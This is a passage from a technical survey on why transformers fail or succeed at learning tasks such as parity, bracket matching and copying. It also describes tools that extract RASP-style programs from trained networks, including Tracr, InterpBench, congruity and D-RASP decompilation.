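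That explanation may still be wrong at eight bits. The theorem on sharp minima concerns very long strings, and Hahn and Rofin's networks fitted parity at 25 bits. Their networks had no causal mask and used learned positional encodings, while those of Altabaa and colleagues had a causal mask, used rotary encodings and were limited to 2,048 training steps. Any of these differences could have caused the different results, and a theory about the function alone cannot explain why one set-up succeeds and the other fails.

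### When the attention pattern is the obstacle

For parity over a whole string of fixed length, the right attention map should be easy to find. An even average of the bits determines the number of 1s, and newly initialized transformers already attend almost evenly. The right map should be harder to find when the answer depends on a hidden subset of the bits.

In the linear-map task of *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the network reads $S$ random bits and then outputs $S$ more. Each output is the parity of $s$ input bits, chosen by a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones that stays fixed throughout training. The correct attention map is therefore known exactly. When predicting output $i$, the network should attend to the inputs marked in row $i$ of $A$.

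The version that stalled for 10,000 steps but converged in under 1,000 with biased attention had $S = 16$ and $s = 8$. To bias the attention, the researchers added a multiple of $A$ to every head's attention scores before the softmax. Each output still required the parity of eight bits, so computing parity was easy once the heads attended to the right positions. The eight-bit failures in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments must have had another cause, because every position was relevant there.

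Without the added bias, networks learned an easier version of the task, with $s = 3$, in sudden jumps. One jump in the loss came when two heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and focused on the inputs for a single row of $A$. Adding heads helped, perhaps because each head searches separately, but adding layers did not. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed on a task that one layer solved reliably.

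The networks also seemed to do well when $s$ equalled $S$, but they may not have learned parity. In this case each output is the parity of all the input bits, so all outputs are the same bit. After the first one, the network can copy the previous output and reach a low average loss without computing any parity.

The second task in the paper uses cellular automata, in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells of the previous state. The pattern is simple, but with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 training steps. Biasing the attention scores towards the correct cells shortened the initial plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of the number of cells.

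Attention can limit language models in the same way. The researchers took Pythia models at the last checkpoint before a skill such as completing a repeated string appeared, and inserted attention maps from the next checkpoint. Replacing the maps of up to 16 heads, with everything else unchanged, recovered most of the improvement. They tested this on single prompts and on models with at most 410 million parameters.

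An earlier experiment supplied the pattern before training on the task instead of during it. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) gave networks shuffled chains of assignments such as "b=-a; c=+b; a=+1" and asked for the value of every variable (here a = 1, b = −1 and c = −1). The chains had 12 variables, but only the first six had labels in training. A BERT model already trained on ordinary text predicted the last six much more accurately than one that started from random weights.

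Zhang and colleagues suspected that pretraining had supplied two useful kinds of attention head, one that attends to other copies of the same token and one that attends to nearby positions. To test this, they trained a new network on random data with a loss that compared its attention maps with these two patterns, a step they call mimicking. They then trained the network on the assignments as usual, and it showed much of the benefit of pretraining without any training on real text. Unlike the attention supervision in the RASP experiments, mimicking ends before training on the task begins, so later training can change the patterns.

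When all 12 variables had labels, the networks with random weights learned to predict the last one before almost all the others. Its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd, so the networks had probably found a shortcut that computes the parity of 12 signs. This is further evidence that training can learn a short parity, even when it isn't designed to teach one.

### Separating the possible causes

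When a transformer fails to learn a task, the theorem behind a construction for that task still holds. The failure also isn't evidence against that construction in particular, because a network that stays at chance has found no solution at all. Parity has several solutions, including the three-layer network in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025). The failure shows only that one training procedure, with one architecture and one budget, did not find any of them. To learn more, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

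Accuracy on the training data is the first thing to check. If it is high while test accuracy is low, the network may need more examples. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, more data improved performance on binary addition and on combining a few bits retrieved from given positions. It did not improve performance on eight-bit parity, and could hardly have helped, because the training set already contained practically every string. Training another architecture on the same data can show whether the examples are enough to learn the task. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier work in which recurrent networks learned parity easily and remained accurate on longer strings, so the examples are sufficient.

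Whether a trained transformer succeeds at a task can depend on its positional encoding. When the task was to track one type of bracket with no limit on nesting depth, networks with rotary encodings learned it only up to 64 pairs. In the tests on longer inputs, only one of 27 combinations of model size and encoding reached 256 pairs, and only with one of its five seeds. That combination used a start token and no positional encoding, which matches the C-RASP program for the task, which counts brackets with uniform attention. Other tasks needed other encodings, so a failure with a single encoding is weak evidence about the architecture.

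Training with extra labels or written intermediate steps tests whether the final answer alone is too weak a training signal. Biasing the attention scores toward the right positions tests whether the network can do the rest of the task. If it still fails, the obstacle is in the values or the feed-forward networks.

The most direct control is to start from the constructed weights, add a little noise and continue training. If the network returns to the solution, the solution is stable and the difficulty is getting near it from a random start. If the network moves away, gradient descent could not keep the solution even after finding it. Chen and Zou did part of this when they set the first layer's attention to the constructed pattern, and their networks then learned the rest. For parity, Chiang and Cholak came closest with a test of a single weight, but they measured the loss around the solution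 without training from there. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the noise such a network can tolerate shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, so the experiment would have to cover a range of lengths.

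## Extracting the program from a trained network

Comparing a network with a construction can only confirm or reject mechanisms that someone has already thought of. This is why the modular-addition networks without circular embeddings remain unexplained. Other researchers try to derive a program from the trained weights. Nobody knows the true program of a trained network, so these researchers first need another way to check that an extraction tool works.

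### Networks with a known program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream.

One of their programs computes the share of x's among the tokens so far. On the input "xacx", a feed-forward network writes the variable `is_x`, with the values 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these values up to each token, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network's vectors have 14 entries: twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer, so anyone who has the labels can read off each step.

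Unlike compiled networks, trained networks can store more variables than their vectors have entries by letting variables share directions, which researchers call superposition. They also usually have layer normalisation, which Tracr omits. To see how gradient descent changes a compiled network, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the 14 entries into fewer and kept all other weights fixed. The loss penalised wrong answers and differences from the original network at every layer. Six entries were enough for the x-counting program. With eight, the network dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the task does not need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

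Compressing a network compiled from a sorting program changed how it stored a variable. The compiled network represents each token's target position as a list of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed one seems to use a single number. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs was only about 0.8. A tool that looks for one entry per position would miss this variable in the compressed network, even though it would find it in the compiled one. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

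In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) provide 86 small transformers with more natural weights. They train each network to follow a known program by including a causal test in the training. For the x-counting program, such a test could use the input "aac", for which the final answer is 0. If the values of `is_x` are replaced with those from "xac", the program returns 1/3. The network must also return 1/3 when the component that represents `is_x` receives its activations from "xac". They introduce a stricter version of the method that also prevents all other components from affecting the answer. Only the networks trained with the strict version implemented the compiled programs correctly.

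*InterpBench* then compares tools that search for the components responsible for a behaviour. ACDC identified the true components substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, but not significantly better than a gradient-based method. *InterpBench* argues that a tool that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on large language models. A tool that passes could still fail on large language models, because each benchmark network has only one algorithm and the strict training prevents a second head from doing the same job as the first.

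A program extracted from a network may also describe its behavior on only some inputs. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) trained GPT-2-large on three tasks so that a linear map could recover the variables of a compiled program from its residual stream. Noise in the directions for these variables hurt performance more than noise in random directions, so the model used the variables. One program checks that each type of bracket balances separately, so it accepts "[(])". The model trained with this program was 98.5 percent accurate on strings three times as long as those in training, compared with 88.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model with a program for counting x's reached 99.2 percent on ordinary test data but 21.9 percent on strings of only x's. If an extraction tool reported the injected program for this model, its report would be accurate for the training data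 but not for many other inputs.

### Comparing two networks without naming their program

Extraction takes a lot of work, so it would help to know when a program found in one network also applies to another. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that does not require knowing either network's program. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

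They make variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map converts the activations of one network into those of another. If two networks work in the same way, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variant. If they work differently, its own variant should be closer nearly every time. In $n$ rounds, each with one comparison per network, let $s$ be the number of times the network's own variant is closer. The score, called congruity, is

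$$1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right| .$$

The score is 1 if the variant is closer in 100 of 200 comparisons, 0.5 if it is closer in 150, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-coded transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using the technique from *InterpBench*, they made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected how closely related the programs were.

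Sun and Toneva also tested language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But to make the variants, they had to know which components were outside the circuit, so the test relied on earlier interpretation work. Intermediate scores also need a baseline, because congruity was 0.48 even between how GPT-2 labels parts of speech and how it predicts the next token of any kind.

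### Rewriting a network as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extract the program itself in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). They wanted to test the RASP length-generalization conjecture, which came from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues and by members of their own group. It holds that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. Accuracy on long inputs cannot show whether this happens because training finds the short program, which would be an obvious explanation.

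Their method begins by rewriting the network as an equivalent program. In a network with one layer and one head, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$. Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ are one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. With query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$, the attention score from $i$ to $j$ splits into four terms:

$$t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j .$$

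The matrix in the first term has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is the score between two tokens. Rotating the residual stream changes $E$, $Q$ and $K$ but not this product, which removes the main obstacle to comparing weights. Each term becomes a `select` line in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses softmax where the original uses zeros and ones. The whole network becomes 13 lines: four for the scores, two that average tokens and positions, one for the feed-forward network, five that convert variables into output scores, and one that adds these up.

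Programs extracted from deeper networks are enormous because every route through the network becomes a separate variable. With four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. Each head in the fourth layer then needs a `select` line for every pair of its 2,000 variables, or 16 million lines across the four heads. The complete program for one such network has 16,201,616 lines.

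### Replacing the divisor in layer normalisation

Layer normalisation prevents this rewriting because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. The standard deviation depends on all the terms together, so the score no longer splits into separate parts. Huang and colleagues assume that dividing by a constant instead would barely change the output, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. They prove that the program and the network compute the same function if the assumption holds exactly. In practice, they learn the constants that best preserve the output. They also cite evidence that language models lose little performance when fine-tuned to satisfy the assumption.

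The assumption excludes some understandable algorithms. For example, the three-layer construction for Markov chains needs normalisation to stop a wrong context from scoring higher than the exact match, and dividing all vectors by the same constant would not do this. The method would therefore fail on a trained network that followed this construction, even though the algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

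### Pruning and simplifying

The next step removes everything not needed to produce the output. Each connection gets a gate, and a closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant that carries no information about the input. Training balances the number of open gates against the difference between the pruned and original networks' predictions. To avoid writing out millions of lines, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole components, then the separate routes through the remaining connections, and finally the individual terms of the attention scores.

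They then try to replace the remaining matrices with simple ones from a library. The identity matrix, for example, means "attend to the same token", and a matrix with 1s just beside the diagonal means "attend to the previous position". They also try to replace the feed-forward networks with simple operations, such as "keep only the largest entry".

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if some program matches the original network on at least 90 percent of inputs, and they select the shortest such program. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every scored position. This standard is strict for long answers. A program that agreed with the network 99 percent of the time at each of 50 positions, independently, would match on only about 61 percent of inputs.

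However, the threshold does not apply to the final, most readable version. Replacing matrices may lower the match by up to 5 percent at each step. The printed programs for two of the additional networks match them on only 80 and 86 percent of inputs. Simple matrices replaced only about a third of the attention and output operations and 19 percent of the feed-forward operations. For the remaining operations, a person has to interpret a heat map or a list of sample inputs and outputs.

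### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Among 11 algorithmic tasks, eight had a network that was still at least 90 percent accurate on the longest inputs, and the method recovered a program for all eight:

| Task | What the recovered program does |
|---|---|
| Most frequent token | averages all tokens and outputs the one with the largest share |
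| Majority of bits | the same with two tokens |
| Three interleaved majorities | averages over every third position |
| Sorting | attends from each number to the next larger one |
| Counting from one number to another | looks up each number's successor and uses attention to start and stop |
| Copying without repeated tokens | induction head |
| Copying without repeated pairs | induction head that matches two tokens |
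| Copying in reverse | finds the current token in the input and outputs the token before it |

For the task of finding the most frequent token, the program extracted from a one-layer network had 56 lines, and the one from a four-layer network had 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. The extracted sorting program differs from the one by Weiss and colleagues, which counts smaller tokens and needs two layers. One layer is enough here because the network outputs its answer one number at a time and can continue from the last number.

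The method failed on the other three tasks: parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. The networks had not fully learned parity or addition even at the training lengths. The best network reached 93.9 percent on parity and 50 percent on addition, so these two failures are weak evidence against the extraction method.

The results on 17 formal languages were more mixed. The method recovered programs for nine of the 14 languages on which a network generalized to longer strings, and for none of the other three. Three of the nine programs are nearly trivial because they don't use attention. The program for strings of only 1s is a constant, and the other two look up the allowed next symbols from the current symbol.

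### Copying by induction

In the copying task, the network reads a start symbol, a list of different numbers and a separator, and then repeats the list. The recovered program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==start))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=favour the end symbol)
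prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

This is the induction head from the hand-built example, with two lines for each of its layers. The separator has no earlier occurrence, so it looks for the start symbol instead. The list 1, 3, 4, 2 gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Stored previous token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 | 4 |
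| Match found at position | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Output | | | | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | end |

At position 9, the match is the separator. The program gives no score for copying a separator, so the small constant preference for the end symbol determines the output.

The method recovered this mechanism without anyone first proposing that the network used it. The program also records what each head copies, which an attention map omits. Here `v=token` means that the first head copies the token, and pruning has removed the option of copying its position.

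### Counting brackets with uniform attention

The language called $D_4$ has one type of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. The network has to mark every symbol that could come next. Its recovered program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty list of selectors means that attention is uniform, so the first line computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol. The feed-forward network then uses these shares to determine which symbols may come next. An opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start symbol. A closing bracket is allowed if opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and the string may end if the two are equal. The start symbol occurs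 once, so its share corresponds to one level of depth.

The table shows the feed-forward network's output for several strings. A positive score means that the symbol is allowed.

| String so far | Share of "(" | Share of ")" | Share of start | Score for "(" | Score for ")" | Score for end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 270.4 | −95.6 | 246.6 |
| ( | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 52.3 | 17.9 | −20.8 |
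| | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.4 | −32.7 | 79.6 |
| (() | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 32.9 | 10.3 | −12.5 |
| (((( | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 |

After four opening brackets, the difference is 0.80, which is exactly four times 0.20, so a fifth is not allowed.

The program resembles the first layer of Yao and colleagues' construction, which also computes depth by uniform averaging. It doesn't help decide between stack-like and uniform attention in their second layer, because with only one type of bracket, the network doesn't need a head that finds the unmatched opening bracket.

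The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 are more complicated and give opening and closing brackets unequal attention. The method recovered nothing for a maximum depth of 3, although that network was perfectly accurate at every tested length. Since the same algorithm would work at every depth, the failure must come from how that particular network uses layer normalisation.

### Chosen networks and failed extractions

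Huang and colleagues trained networks with 108 combinations of settings and kept the one that generalized best for each task. The results therefore describe unusually good networks. In a separate experiment, they trained ten networks for each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Generalized to longer inputs | Program recovered | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
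| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 yielded a program, but at least three networks in each group are not in the other. Generalization and recovery therefore agree perfectly in the main set of algorithmic tasks partly because of which networks that set contains.

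The link is also partly a result of how the test works, because a program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those the network gets wrong. If the mistakes are irregular, no short program will match them, even if the network follows a simple algorithm on short inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on long inputs, and tried to extract programs using only short inputs. This worked for three of them. The other three still could not be simplified, which is better evidence that some accurate networks have no short program of this kind.

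On five of the formal languages, by contrast, networks generalised perfectly but yielded no program. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to layer normalisation. However, when they pruned with the original normalisation in place, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections. Removing the assumption about normalisation would therefore not be enough to produce short programs for most of them.

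One of the five is a language equivalent to remembering the most recently stored bit. C-RASP cannot express it, so the theory gives no reason to expect a short counting program. The network's success on long strings seems to contradict the theory, but Huang and colleagues point out that they had not designed difficult test strings for this language. The results support the conjecture as a tendency, but it is not yet clear whether the exceptions are due to the theory, the tool or the test data.

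### Several programs for one behaviour

The extracted program also depends on how strongly the researchers prune. For 21 networks, Huang and colleagues compared all pruning runs with at least a 90 percent match. Every run gave the same program for ten of the networks. For 17, each run's set of connections either contained the published set or was contained in it, so most differences were in how many connections the runs kept.

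A network's mechanism can change during training. One network learned to copy strings without repeated pairs. At step 3,300, its program matched the last two tokens separately and added the two attention scores. Later in training, a feed-forward network combined three tokens into a single variable, and attention compared these combinations. Accuracy was nearly the same at both points, so only the extracted programs revealed the change.

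A high match does not prove that a program is the only correct description, as the many explanations of the XOR network showed. Besides deleting parts of the original, the method learns constants for the deleted connections, refits feed-forward networks and retrains some of the remaining matrices. Part of the agreement could come from this fitting. Running the same procedure on a randomised network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would show how much.

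The method currently applies to networks that add absolute positional encodings to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does. With the rotary encodings common in newer models, the attention score for two tokens also depends on the distance between them, so a single matrix cannot describe it. Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data involves too many tasks and too much knowledge. They suggest looking for smaller programs within language models, since induction heads already occur in them.

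Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead modify the transformer before training so that it can be converted into code afterward. This avoids much of the pruning and fitting, but it cannot explain an ordinary network that is already trained.
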